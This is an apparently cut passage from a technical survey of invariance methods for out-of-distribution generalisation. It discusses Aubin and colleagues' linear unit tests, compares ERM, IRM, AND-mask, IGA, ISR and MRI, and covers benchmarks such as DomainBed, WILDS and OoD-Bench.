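$$x_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_e^2 I), \quad \tilde{y} \sim \mathcal{N}(W x_{\text{inv}},\sigma_e^2 I), \quad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(V\tilde{y}, I), \quad y = \sum_k \tilde{y}_k.$$

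The five invariant inputs are the causes. A random matrix $W$ turns them into five intermediate quantities $\tilde{y}$, whose sum is the target $y$. The spurious inputs are effects, which another random matrix $V$ produces from $\tilde{y}$. The noise level $\sigma_e$ is 0.1, 1.5 and 2 in the three environments.

A version with one cause and one effect shows the trap. Let $Y$ equal the cause $X_1$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and let the effect $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus noise of standard deviation 1. The best prediction of $Y$ from both is

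$$\frac{X_1 + \sigma_e^2 X_2}{1+\sigma_e^2}.$$

The effect helps predict $Y$ because it carries information about the noise in $Y$, which the cause does not. But the best weight on the effect is 0.01 in the quietest environment, 0.69 in the next and 0.80 in the noisiest. If a model uses only the cause, the best weight on it is 1 in all three. ERM fits a compromise across the environments that includes the effect, so its predictions get worse when the effect stops tracking $Y$.

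The problem is designed so that several families of methods fail. Domain-adversarial methods look for features with the same distribution in every environment, but here the spread of the causes changes. Invariant causal prediction requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment, and the changing noise violates that. Some methods match feature distributions within each class, which is hard to do when the target is continuous.

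The equations in the paper don't match its reported scores, so the published code is a better starting point for rebuilding this test. The paper gives 0.1, 1.5 and 2 as variances and defines $y$ as an average, which would make the oracle's squared error about 0.02, 0.3 and 0.4. The reported errors are 0.05, 11.27 and 19.93. These fit the version above, where the three values are standard deviations and $y$ is a sum.

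### Example 2: cows and camels

Example 2 turns the cows-and-camels story into numbers. Let $a$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and let $b$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. Each invariant input is a small, noisy copy of the animal, and each spurious input is a large, noisy copy of the background:

$$x_{\text{inv}} = 0.01\,(a + \text{noise}), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = b + \text{noise}.$$

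The label is 1 if the invariant inputs add up to more than zero. In the three environments, the background matches the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time, and the share of cows is 30%, 50% and 70%.

The animal inputs determine the label completely, so a perfect score is possible. But they are 100 times smaller than the background inputs, so a model needs weights 100 times larger to give them the same influence. Gradient descent takes a long time to build up such weights, and most forms of regularisation discourage them. Predicting from the background is correct at least 95% of the time.

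The problem is also meant to expose a weakness in methods whose invariance penalty depends on training error, such as IRM. If a model makes almost no training error, rescaling its output can hardly reduce that error, so the IRMv1 penalty is close to zero whichever inputs the model uses. Aubin and colleagues warn that adding dimensions makes a model more likely to reach zero training error from the background alone.

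A weakness of this design is that a classifier can pass without being designed to look for invariance. Cows on sand and camels on grass are rare in training, but they do occur, so shuffling the backgrounds makes them more common without creating any new combination. A classifier that gets all four combinations right in training will therefore pass.

### Example 3: a small invariant margin

In Example 3, the invariant inputs separate the two classes only narrowly. Let $s$ be $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, with equal probability. Then

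$$x_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(0.1\,s\,\mathbf{1},\ 0.1^2 I), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(s\,\mu_e,\ 0.1^2 I),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Each environment has its own vector $\mu_e$, with entries drawn from a Gaussian of mean 0 and variance 1. The spurious inputs thus place the classes roughly ten times further apart than the invariant inputs do, but in a different direction in each environment.

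This would be easy to detect with enough environments, but with three environments and five spurious inputs, some combination of the spurious inputs separates the classes equally well in all three, for the same reason that the sum of greenness and brightness did in the last section. That combination makes practically no errors in training, while the best invariant rule is wrong about 1.3% of the time. To find the invariant rule, a method must therefore allow a slightly higher training error, which ERM does not do because it minimises training error.

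The error is 1.3% if the standard deviation is 0.1, as in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022). Aubin and colleagues print 0.1 as the variance, but a variance of 0.1 would raise the error to 24% and could not produce the near-zero oracle error they report.

Aubin and colleagues point out that the invariant rule here performs best in the worst case but is not causal. The label produces the features, and no input causes the label, so a method could pass this test without discovering any causes.

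### The rotated versions

The other three problems, Examples 1s, 2s and 3s ("s" for "scrambled"), use the same equations but multiply the input vector by a random rotation matrix that is the same in every environment. Each observed input is then a mixture of invariant and spurious inputs. A linear model can undo the rotation, so the best achievable error stays the same.

Methods that select inputs cannot work after rotation, because every subset of the inputs then includes spurious ones. Aubin and colleagues therefore left invariant causal prediction, which is one of these methods, out of their comparison.

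### Four methods and their scores

Aubin and colleagues compared ERM, IRMv1 and two newer methods, AND-mask and inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA). Both newer methods use gradients, the directions in which training would move the model's weights to reduce its error.

AND-mask compares the gradients from the different environments and updates a weight only if most of them agree in sign. Ordinary training averages the gradients, so one environment can move a weight even if the others disagree. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) compares this averaging to a logical "or" of patterns, which the mask replaces with something closer to an "and".

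IGA comes from Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* It adds a penalty for gradients that differ between environments. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\theta) \;+\; \lambda\,\operatorname{trace}\,\operatorname{Var}_e\big(\nabla_\theta R^e(\theta)\big),$$

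where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The penalty is zero when every environment would change the weights in the same way.

For each method, Aubin and colleagues tried 20 random hyperparameter settings with 10,000 training steps each, and kept the setting with the lowest validation error. They repeated this process 50 times with new data. The table averages their results over the three environments. The rows for Examples 1 and 1s show mean squared error, and the other rows show the share of wrong answers.

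| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | AND-mask | IGA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 13.36 | 11.15 | 10.59 | 17.47 | 10.42 |
| Example 1s | 13.33 | 11.06 | 11.24 | 17.68 | 10.45 |
| Example 2 | 42% | 45% | 44% | 45% | 0% |
| Example 2s | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Example 3 | 48% | 49% | 34% | 47% | 0% |
| Example 3s | 48% | 49% | 47% | 48% | 0% |

IRMv1 and AND-mask come close to the oracle on Example 1. Most of the error there is unavoidable noise, so the methods are easier to compare in the environment with the least noise. The oracle's error in that environment is 0.05, compared with 0.11 for AND-mask, 0.20 for IRMv1, 1.62 for ERM and 4.47 for IGA.

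On Example 2, a classifier that looks only at the background would be wrong on 43%, 50% and 42% of the shuffled examples in the three environments. IRMv1 has the same error rates, and IGA's are within a percentage point of them, so both methods seem to have learned nothing about the animals. In the first environment, where 70% of the animals are camels, always answering "camel" would have produced fewer errors.

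On Example 3, most methods do little better than chance, again because they rely on the spurious inputs. AND-mask averages 34% error, but with a standard deviation of about 22 points, so it apparently solves the problem in some repeats and fails in others. This may be because the mask fails to block a spurious input whose mean has the same sign in all three environments. Each spurious input has roughly a one in four chance of this, so with five of them there is about a 76% chance that the mask will miss at least one. On Example 3s, where every weight affects both kinds of feature, AND-mask loses almost all of its advantage.

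### More environments and more spurious inputs

According to the theory, three environments are too few for Example 3, so a failure there is weak evidence against a method whose guarantee requires more. Aubin and colleagues therefore also varied the number of environments from two to ten, keeping the number of spurious inputs at five.

AND-mask and IRMv1 approach the optimum on Example 3 with about six environments, one more than the number of spurious inputs. With six or more, no combination of spurious inputs gives the same boundary in every environment. IRMv1 does just as well on Example 3s, but AND-mask does much worse. Both methods stay close to the oracle on Examples 1 and 1s, and both do worse than ERM on Examples 2 and 2s. IGA is no better than ERM except on Example 2, where it improves a lot with more environments, but this improvement disappears on Example 2s.

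Six environments are not enough to stop ERM from using the shortcut. ERM only needs a combination of spurious inputs that puts each class on the correct side in every training environment, even if the boundary differs between environments. For random means, and ignoring the noise, Wendel's theorem puts the probability that such a combination exists at 97% for six environments and 50% for ten. Example 3 should therefore best separate a method that looks for invariance from one that only minimises error when there are between six and ten environments.

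In another experiment, Aubin and colleagues kept three environments and five invariant inputs and varied the number of spurious inputs. On Examples 1 and 1s, extra spurious inputs made no difference to AND-mask and IRMv1, but a single one made IGA fail. On Examples 3 and 3s, every method got worse as the number of spurious inputs grew. The same happened on Examples 2 and 2s until there were as many spurious inputs as invariant ones.

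### Longer training changes the results

In a later version of their paper, Koyama and Yamaguchi reran four of the problems with the published code but trained every model for 50,000 steps instead of 10,000. They used fewer random seeds and their own search range for IGA's penalty weight. These are their error rates with three and with ten training environments:

| Problem | Environments | ERM | IRMv1 | AND-mask | IGA | Oracle |
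|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 2 | 3 | 2% | 46% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Example 2 | 10 | 0% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Example 2s | 3 | 8% | 45% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Example 2s | 10 | 0% | 47% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Example 3 | 3 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 1% |
| Example 3 | 10 | 6% | 8% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Example 3s | 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Example 3s | 10 | 3% | 1% | 51% | 2% | 1% |

With three environments, a larger training budget cuts ERM's error on Example 2 from 42% to 2%. Aubin and colleagues had written that ERM absorbs the spurious correlation in all of their datasets, but this no longer holds for Example 2, where ERM gets the rare combinations right by continuing to reduce its training error. The original result mostly reflected how quickly an optimiser can build up large weights, which may matter in practice but isn't what people normally mean by invariance.

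IGA now solves both versions of Example 2. Koyama and Yamaguchi think the scores differ from the original ones mostly because of longer training and an extra parameter that they had not trained in the earlier version of their method. Even with more training, IRMv1 still gets about 46% wrong, the error rate one would expect from a classifier that uses only the background.

Example 3 is a much better test of invariance. With three environments, only AND-mask improves on 50% error, and only on the unrotated version. With five, the error on Example 3 is 1% for AND-mask, 23% for IRMv1, 36% for IGA and 37% for ERM, with very large spreads for all but AND-mask. IRMv1 is still at 23% with seven environments, whereas in the original experiments it was close to the optimum with about six. With ten, ERM comes within a few points of the specialised methods.

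Koyama and Yamaguchi did not run Examples 1 and 1s. Their theory requires the whole distribution of the label, given the invariant features, to be the same in every environment. In Example 1, the average label for given causes is the same everywhere, but the noise level varies. The IRM condition concerns only the average, so Example 1 is a fair test of IRM but lies outside the theory behind IGA. Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that IGA finds the cause-only predictor in a similar regression problem with constant noise, where only the strength of the effect varies. Leaving out Example 1 is defensible, but it was also the problem on which IGA had scored worst, well behind ERM. Their tables do not show how IGA performs when noise levels differ, as they surely do between hospitals.

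### No pass mark

Aubin and colleagues set no threshold for passing. They write that no method comes close to the oracle on any problem, except for IRMv1 and AND-mask on Example 1. But IRMv1's average error is slightly lower on Example 1s (11.06) than on Example 1 (11.15), and the oracle's error is almost the same on both, so it is hard to see why IRMv1 should be an exception only on Example 1.

One way to score a method is by how much of the gap between ERM and the oracle it closes. IRMv1 closes 75% of the gap on Example 1 and 79% on Example 1s, while AND-mask closes 94% and 73%. With a pass mark of 70%, both methods pass both tests. With a pass mark of 90%, only AND-mask passes, and only on Example 1. (On the same scale, IRM closed 89% of the gap on Coloured MNIST.) The suite would be more useful with an agreed threshold, even an arbitrary one, because without one, anyone who proposes a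 method can decide whether it has passed after seeing the results.

### Validation data that still contain the shortcut

The rule for choosing hyperparameters also affects the scores. Aubin and colleagues choose the setting with the lowest validation error, and the validation data have the same spurious correlations as the training data. On Example 3, a model that uses the shortcut has a validation error near zero, while the correct model has an error of about 1.3%. If one of the 20 settings yields the correct model and another yields the shortcut model, the rule selects the shortcut model. Example 1 has the same problem, because using the effects lowers the validation error. On Example 2, the rule tends to select the correct model, because the animal inputs predict the label perfectly and the background doesn't.

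A method may score poorly on Example 3 because it never found the invariant rule, or because it found the rule in some runs but the selection rule discarded them. The published averages don't distinguish between these two explanations. A tester could also report the lowest test error among the 20 settings, which would show whether the method can find the invariant rule at all.

The protocol is still fair, since people who train models on real data rarely have a validation set without the shortcut either. But a score on this suite depends on both the method and the selection rule, so a better rule might change it.

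De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo (2022), in *Enhancing Unit-Tests for Invariance Discovery*, found that established algorithms could solve one of the six problems just by tuning hyperparameters better. They then proposed a revised suite, on which AND-mask did best among the methods they tried. They also added an image-classification task with spurious correlations, which supported the result. They limit the claim to their own hyperparameter search. Orvieto and Parascandolo also co-wrote the paper that introduced AND-mask, so an independent comparison would be useful.

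### What shuffling leaves out

Shuffling the spurious inputs has a good theoretical reason behind it. Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that an invariant feature gives the best worst-case predictor under the *controllability condition*. Roughly, this condition requires that every possible environment have a modified version in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label. For example, a dog photographed on grass could also be photographed in a studio, in the same light and wind but in front of a green screen, so that the background adds no information. Shuffling does the same for the spurious inputs in Examples 2 and 3. If shuffled environments count as possible environments, the invariant rule is therefore the best worst-case predictor.

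Shuffling only breaks a correlation, but a new environment may reverse it, as the test environment of Coloured MNIST did. On Example 3, a reversal would at most about double the test error. About half of the shuffled examples get spurious inputs from their own class and half from the other class, and the test error is the average of the errors on these two halves. A model with a test error of 1% would therefore have an error of at most about 2% if all the spurious inputs came from the wrong class.

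A method that passes could still fail in new environments, because the test uses the same environments as training, with the same noise levels and the same vectors $\mu_e$. If a regression model for Example 1 puts a small weight $\delta$ on one of the effects, then after shuffling this adds $\delta^2$ times the variance of that effect to the squared error, which may be too little to notice. In an environment where the effect is ten times larger, the same weight would add at least a hundred times as much. The guarantee was supposed to cover such environments, but the suite has none like them. A tester who has the equations could easily generate them, along with environments where the correlations are reversed, and report the worst result.

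### Later methods

Invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR), from Wang and colleagues, has the clearest record on the suite. It starts from the observation that in a model like Example 3, only the spurious features differ between environments once the class is fixed. One version, ISR-Mean, works as follows:

1. Compute the average input of one class in each training environment.
2. Find the directions in which these averages don't vary, using principal component analysis. With unlimited data, these are the directions free of spurious features.
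3. Project all the data onto those directions and train an ordinary classifier with ERM.

ISR-Mean removes the spurious features if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and no environment's vector of spurious means is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. IRM needs the same number of environments in this model. ISR-Mean has the advantage that every step has a single solution that standard algorithms reliably find, so a failure can't be due to a stuck optimiser or too short a training run.

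The other version, ISR-Cov, compares the class's covariances instead of its averages. For two environments, the covariances differ by

$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\,BB^{\top},$$

where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of the spurious features in the two environments, and the matrix $B$ describes how those features enter the input. The difference contains only spurious directions, and two environments are enough to find them, however many spurious features there are. But this works only if the two variances differ.

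Wang and colleagues ran both versions on the four classification problems, with 50 random seeds and two to ten environments. Both match the oracle on Examples 2 and 2s with only a few environments. They match it on Examples 3 and 3s once there are more than five environments, while IRMv1 and the other methods need more. The spurious variance in Example 3 is the same in every environment, which violates the assumption behind ISR-Cov, so Wang and colleagues built variants in which the spurious standard deviation varies between 0.1 and 0.3. ISR-Cov matches the oracle on these variants with two environments, and the other methods do about as well as before.

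These results support the theorems, with two qualifications. First, both versions of ISR need to know the number of invariant dimensions, which the test designers set to five. With unlimited data, one could determine this number from the analysis, but with real data one would have to guess. Second, the small scale of the animal inputs in Example 2, which hinders gradient descent, probably helps ISR-Mean. The averages of such small inputs hardly vary between environments, so the method classifies those inputs as invariant first. It might perform poorly if the invariant inputs were large and noisy.

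Wang and colleagues left out Examples 1 and 1s because they are regression problems. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), an extended version of their paper, uses the same four classification problems as its linear unit tests. IGA's designers and Wang and colleagues left out the only problem on which IRMv1 had done well, so no method in these comparisons has a good published score on all six problems.

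Information-bottleneck IRM, which Ahuja and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds a penalty on how much information the representation keeps about the input. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), the penalty is meant to reduce IRM's failures when the invariant features contain all the information about the label. This is the case in Examples 2 and 2s. Once a model uses the animal inputs, the background doesn't improve its predictions, so the penalty favours models that ignore it. The argument doesn't apply to Examples 1 and 3, where the spurious inputs do improve predictions in training.

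Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, reverse the IRM condition. IRM requires the average label to be the same in every environment for a given output of the model. Their method, called MRI, requires the average output to be the same for a given label. In the practical version, this becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{e_1}[f(x)\,y] = \mathbb{E}_{e_2}[f(x)\,y]$$

for every pair of training environments. For a linear model, this is a linear equation in the weights. In a problem with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments, the only solutions are models that ignore the spurious feature. The IRMv1 constraints also allow non-invariant solutions here, as they did in the two-bit example. Huh and Baidya prove that, in linear problems, MRI removes all spurious features if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the environments are diverse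 enough.

They tested MRI on problems of their own instead of the six unit tests. The conditions of their theorem show what one could expect on the suite. MRI assumes that the label and the invariant features have the same distributions in every environment. This is true of Examples 3 and 3s, so MRI should solve both with six or more environments. The spread of the causes changes in Example 1 and the share of cows changes in Example 2, so the guarantee covers neither. (Example 2 might work anyway. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, cows and camels are mirror images, and the average product of an animal input and the label doesn't depend on the share of cows.)

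On an image task where the coarse shape of a wave pattern is the invariant feature and its fine texture is the spurious one, MRI reached 85% to 86% test accuracy, compared with 86% for the oracle baseline and 50% for ERM. Information-bottleneck IRM did much worse than MRI on the same task, over 50 random hyperparameter settings. IRMv1 reached 52% with the usual penalty and 77% with the augmented Lagrangian method, which enforces constraints more reliably. As with the longer training runs on Example 2, part of the apparent flaw in the objective was a problem with the optimisation.

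Some work from 2026 still uses simple linear models to study invariance. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) explains invariance with the regression problem behind Example 1. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ERM with IRMv1 on text. A language model with fixed weights turns each text into 768 numbers, and both methods train only a linear layer on top of them. As in the unit tests, any difference between the methods must come from the training objective, since the features and the trainable weights are identical. Unlike the unit-test data, however, the 768 numbers don't come from equations written for the test. There are also only two training environments, which in the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues are enough to guarantee an invariant solution only if there is a single spurious dimension.

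## Do methods with guarantees beat ordinary training on real data?

In most published comparisons, methods with guarantees don't beat ordinary training. On photographs, medical images and tables of personal records, carefully tuned empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method, does about as well as invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and related methods, and sometimes better. Researchers mostly accept this result but disagree about whether to blame the methods, their assumptions or the test data.

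### Hiding one environment at a time

Aubin and colleagues could shuffle the spurious inputs in their unit tests because they had written the equations. Doing the same to a photograph requires knowing which parts of it are spurious, so testers hold out a whole environment instead. With X-rays from hospitals A, B, C and D, they train on A, B and C and measure accuracy at D. They repeat this for each of the other hospitals and average the four scores. In this leave-one-environment-out design, each trained model is still tested on only one new hospital.

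By 2020 there were dozens of published scores of this kind, but papers differed in their datasets, networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a testbed called DomainBed to run the competing methods under equal conditions ("domain" is another word for environment). Its first release has seven image datasets:

- Coloured MNIST, and Rotated MNIST, where each environment turns the digits by a different angle.
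- Terra Incognita, the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues.
- PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet, which show everyday objects. An environment here is a separate photo collection or a visual style, such as cartoons or sketches.

The nine training methods include ERM, IRM, a method that gives extra weight to environments with large errors, and four that push the features to have similar distributions in every environment. For each method and each hidden environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the entire study three times with new random choices, so that the error bars would reflect luck in the hyperparameter search. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

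### Which data may choose the model?

A search over 20 settings produces 20 models, and researchers have to choose one. In ordinary machine learning, they choose the model that does best on held-out data from the test distribution, but in out-of-distribution generalisation that distribution is supposed to be unknown.

Held-out data from the training environments still contain the shortcut, as they did in the linear unit tests. On Coloured MNIST with the reversed environment hidden, a tester who uses such data to choose a model will pick one that uses colour over one that uses shape. A larger validation set wouldn't help, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training environments.

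If we chose between models using labelled data from the hidden environment, we would pick the shape model. But the environment would then no longer be new, because its labels would have influenced the choice. A team that wants to use its model at an unfamiliar hospital has no such labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that with unlimited access to the test environment, one could train on it.

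A third option is to choose hyperparameters by leaving out one training environment at a time. For each setting, the tester trains on the other training environments and measures accuracy on the one left out. The tester then retrains on all the training environments with the best setting. This method assumes that the environments are random draws from one population. It doesn't help on Coloured MNIST when the reversed environment is hidden, because colour predicts the label well in both remaining environments.

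Each selection rule relies on an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, and no experiment on the training data can confirm that assumption. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without its own selection rule is incomplete. By that standard IRM was incomplete, since its theorem doesn't cover the choice of $\lambda$.

They report results under all three rules. When they used the test environment to choose settings, they evaluated each method there only 20 times, once per setting, and used only the final version of each network. The table shows average accuracy in the hidden environments.

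| Data used to choose the model | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST | ERM, all seven | IRM, all seven | Best method, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| One training environment left out at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

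Whichever rule applies, no method beats ERM's average by more than one point.

Each Coloured MNIST score is an average over three environments, each hidden in turn, so a score near 50% can include an almost total failure in one of them. This matters because the guarantee is about the worst environment. When the reversed environment is hidden, a model that learns colour scores about 10%. When either of the others is hidden, the two training environments have opposite colour correlations, which roughly cancel when ERM pools them, so ERM should learn shape and score about 75%. The average of the three scores is then 53%, close to the 52.0% in the table.

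The 34.2% probably arises because the rehearsals can favour settings that barely train the network. If the training data include the reversed environment, each rehearsal trains the network on one environment and tests it on the other. A fully trained network learns the first environment's colour rule and does much worse than chance on the second, while a barely trained one gets about 50%. Coloured MNIST alone accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points by which ERM's average falls under this rule.

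IRM has a clear advantage on Coloured MNIST only when the tester may look at the test environment. Its small lead over ERM in the last row is due to that one dataset. On the other six, IRM is 1.8 points behind ERM on average, even with the same access.

One could instead choose the model that looks most invariant. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that measures of conditional independence picked better models than validation accuracy did. Choosing by these measures doesn't reward a model for using an unstable shortcut that is accurate in training. But no such measure can detect every kind of dependence, which is the problem Shah and Peters identified.

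### How ordinary was the ordinary training?

ERM scored higher in DomainBed than any method had in the earlier papers that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz surveyed. It reached 85.7% on PACS, where the previous best was 84.5%, and 67.5% on Office-Home, where the previous best was 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, and add that some rival methods might improve in the same way.

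Data augmentation means altering the training images at random. In DomainBed, this included cropping, flipping, changing the colours and turning 10% of the images grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features. If colour is a shortcut, random colour changes weaken it, while the greyscale images used for the oracle baseline on Coloured MNIST removed it completely. The "ordinary" training therefore already relied on a guess about what would change between environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used no augmentation on the two MNIST datasets, where anyone who knows how the designers made the data could undo the shift.

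DomainBed compares invariance methods with the best that practitioners could do without them. This is probably more useful than a comparison with pooling data and minimising the error alone, but it doesn't show that those two steps are enough.

### Hospitals and camera traps in WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that their own datasets were realistic, because somebody who wants to classify cartoons can collect a few labelled cartoons instead of hoping that a model trained on photographs will work on them. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a better test.

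WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues presented in 2021, collects datasets of this kind, including medical images, satellite images and text. In its Camelyon17 dataset, a model classifies microscope images of small patches of lymph-node tissue by whether they contain a tumour. The environments are hospitals. Three supply the training images, a fourth supplies images for choosing the model, and a fifth supplies the test images. In the iWildCam dataset, the model identifies the animal in a camera-trap photograph, and the test photographs come from cameras that supplied no training images.

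Using a separate validation hospital to select models is a sensible compromise. A shortcut that works only at the training hospitals should do badly at the validation hospital, and the test hospital stays unseen. But with only one validation hospital, a shortcut may work there and still fail at another hospital.

*A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compares methods using scores from the public WILDS leaderboard and, much like DomainBed, finds that most of them, including IRM, perform about as well as ERM. It also proposes a new method that improves on ERM on almost all of the WILDS datasets the paper covers. Designers of new methods often report such gains, and DomainBed's results are a reason to wait for an independent comparison.

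### Diversity shift and correlation shift

An average over many datasets could hide the fact that a method helps with some shifts and does harm with others. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of shift. In a *diversity shift*, the test data contain features that never occurred in training, such as pencil lines when all the training images were photographs. In a *correlation shift*, the same features occur in the training and test data, but their relation to the label changes, as with colour in Coloured MNIST.

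To measure both, let $z$ stand for the features that don't determine the label, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities in the training and test environments. $S$ contains the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the environments, and $T$ those that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

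Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. Suppose colour matches the label 10% of the time in training and 90% of the time at test, with red and green equally common in both. Every colour occurs in both environments, so $D_{\text{div}} = 0$. For each colour, the square root is 0.5 and the differences over the two labels add up to 1.6. Multiplying these two values, summing over both colours and halving gives $D_{\text{cor}} = 0.8$.

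For real images, nobody has a list of the features in $z$, so Ye and colleagues estimate the two numbers in four steps:

1. Train a network to tell, from an image and its label, which environment they came from.
2. Keep the internal features that this network has learned, because they capture what differs between the environments.
3. Estimate how common each feature value is in each environment, and assign it to $S$ if one of the two densities is close to zero and to $T$ otherwise.
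4. Approximate both integrals by random sampling.

In the colour example, the procedure estimated a correlation shift of 0.67, somewhat below the 0.8 from the definition, and a diversity shift of 0.00. When the test digits were blue instead, the diversity shift was 0.93 and the correlation shift 0.00. The procedure needs labelled test data, so researchers can use it to describe a benchmark, but a hospital can't use it to detect a shift in advance. It also assumes that the features that determine the label do so in the same way in both environments.

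Most of the datasets had almost entirely one kind of shift. PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 mainly have diversity shift. Coloured MNIST, NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles) and a modified version of CelebA (celebrity faces) mainly have correlation shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already noticed that Coloured MNIST was the only one of their seven datasets in which the environment clearly affects the relation between image and label. DomainBed therefore mostly tested how well methods cope with unfamiliar-looking images, whereas IRM is designed to handle unstable correlations.

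Ye and colleagues compared 16 methods, and none did better than ERM on both diversity shift and correlation shift. The highest-ranked methods on diversity shift were RSC, which mutes the features a network relies on most during training, and MMD, which matches feature distributions. The highest-ranked on correlation shift were VREx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, and GroupDRO, which gives extra weight to the environments with the largest errors.

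I would not read much into these rankings.

A method gained a point on a dataset if it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error. On PACS that error was 0.0, so a method with 81.6% accuracy gained a point over ERM's 81.5%. MMD tied for first on the diversity-shift datasets, although its average accuracy on them was 69.7%, below ERM's 70.5%. On Camelyon17, 15 of the 16 methods scored between 93.5% and 95.5%, so most of them differed too little to rank usefully.

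The accuracies on the correlation-shift datasets are more informative:

| Method | Coloured MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| IRM | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| VREx | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| GroupDRO | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| AND-mask | 27.2% | 86.2% | 71.2% |
| IGA | 29.7% | 86.2% | 71.0% |

IRM doubles ERM's score on Coloured MNIST, scores lower than ERM on CelebA, and leads on NICO by less than the standard error. AND-mask and IGA, which each solved some of the linear unit tests, are no better than ERM on any of the three datasets. Ye and colleagues got these results even though they used test-environment data to select the models for Coloured MNIST and CelebA, which should have favoured methods whose results depend heavily on how a penalty is tuned.

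### IRM on language, from artificial to natural shortcuts

Coloured MNIST and CelebA differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell where IRM's advantage disappears. Dranker, He and Belinkov's *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* makes this kind of change in stages. Its task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis.

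The first stage used entirely artificial data. The premise was a single letter, and the correct answer was "implies" if the hypothesis began with the same letter. Dranker and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels and appended another letter to the hypothesis as a shortcut. This letter matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. At test, it always indicated the wrong answer. ERM scored 85.3% in training and 0% at test, while IRM scored 75.4% and 100%, as the theory predicts.

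Next they added an artificial shortcut to real sentences from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by people. They put a marker word in front of each hypothesis, and the marker matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They then trained BERT, a pretrained language model, with both methods. A third model, trained without markers, was the oracle baseline.

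| Test examples whose marker matches the label | ERM | IRM | Trained without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.5% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| 33% | 85.2% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 0% | 79.2% | 83.5% | 88.9% |

When every marker is wrong, IRM closes 44% of the gap between ERM and the oracle baseline. ERM's accuracy doesn't collapse as it did with single letters, because the sentences themselves predict the label about 90% of the time and the marker only 80%, so IRM has less lost accuracy to recover.

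The last stage used shortcuts that were already in the data. In SNLI, a hypothesis that contains a negation often has the label "contradiction". In MNLI, a similar collection, a premise that shares many words with the hypothesis often implies it. To build environments, Dranker and colleagues trained a model on the shortcut alone and sorted the examples by whether its confident predictions were right. They then sampled from these groups so that the shortcut gave the right label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

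On SNLI examples where the shortcut misleads, IRM scored 65.1% and ERM 62.6%. On MNLI, scored by F1 because the classes were unequal in size, IRM got 64.1 and ERM 62.7. These gains are small, given that IRM's results varied between random seeds by about 2 points on SNLI and 4 on MNLI. IRM also lost 6 points on SNLI examples where the shortcut was right, and it did no better than ERM on two challenge sets built by other researchers.

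IRM tended to beat ordinary training only when the shortcut was common and strong and training data were plentiful. With smaller datasets, some IRM runs produced a model that ignored its input and scored close to chance. The people who labelled the sentences agreed less often on the misleading examples, so it isn't clear how much room for improvement there was.

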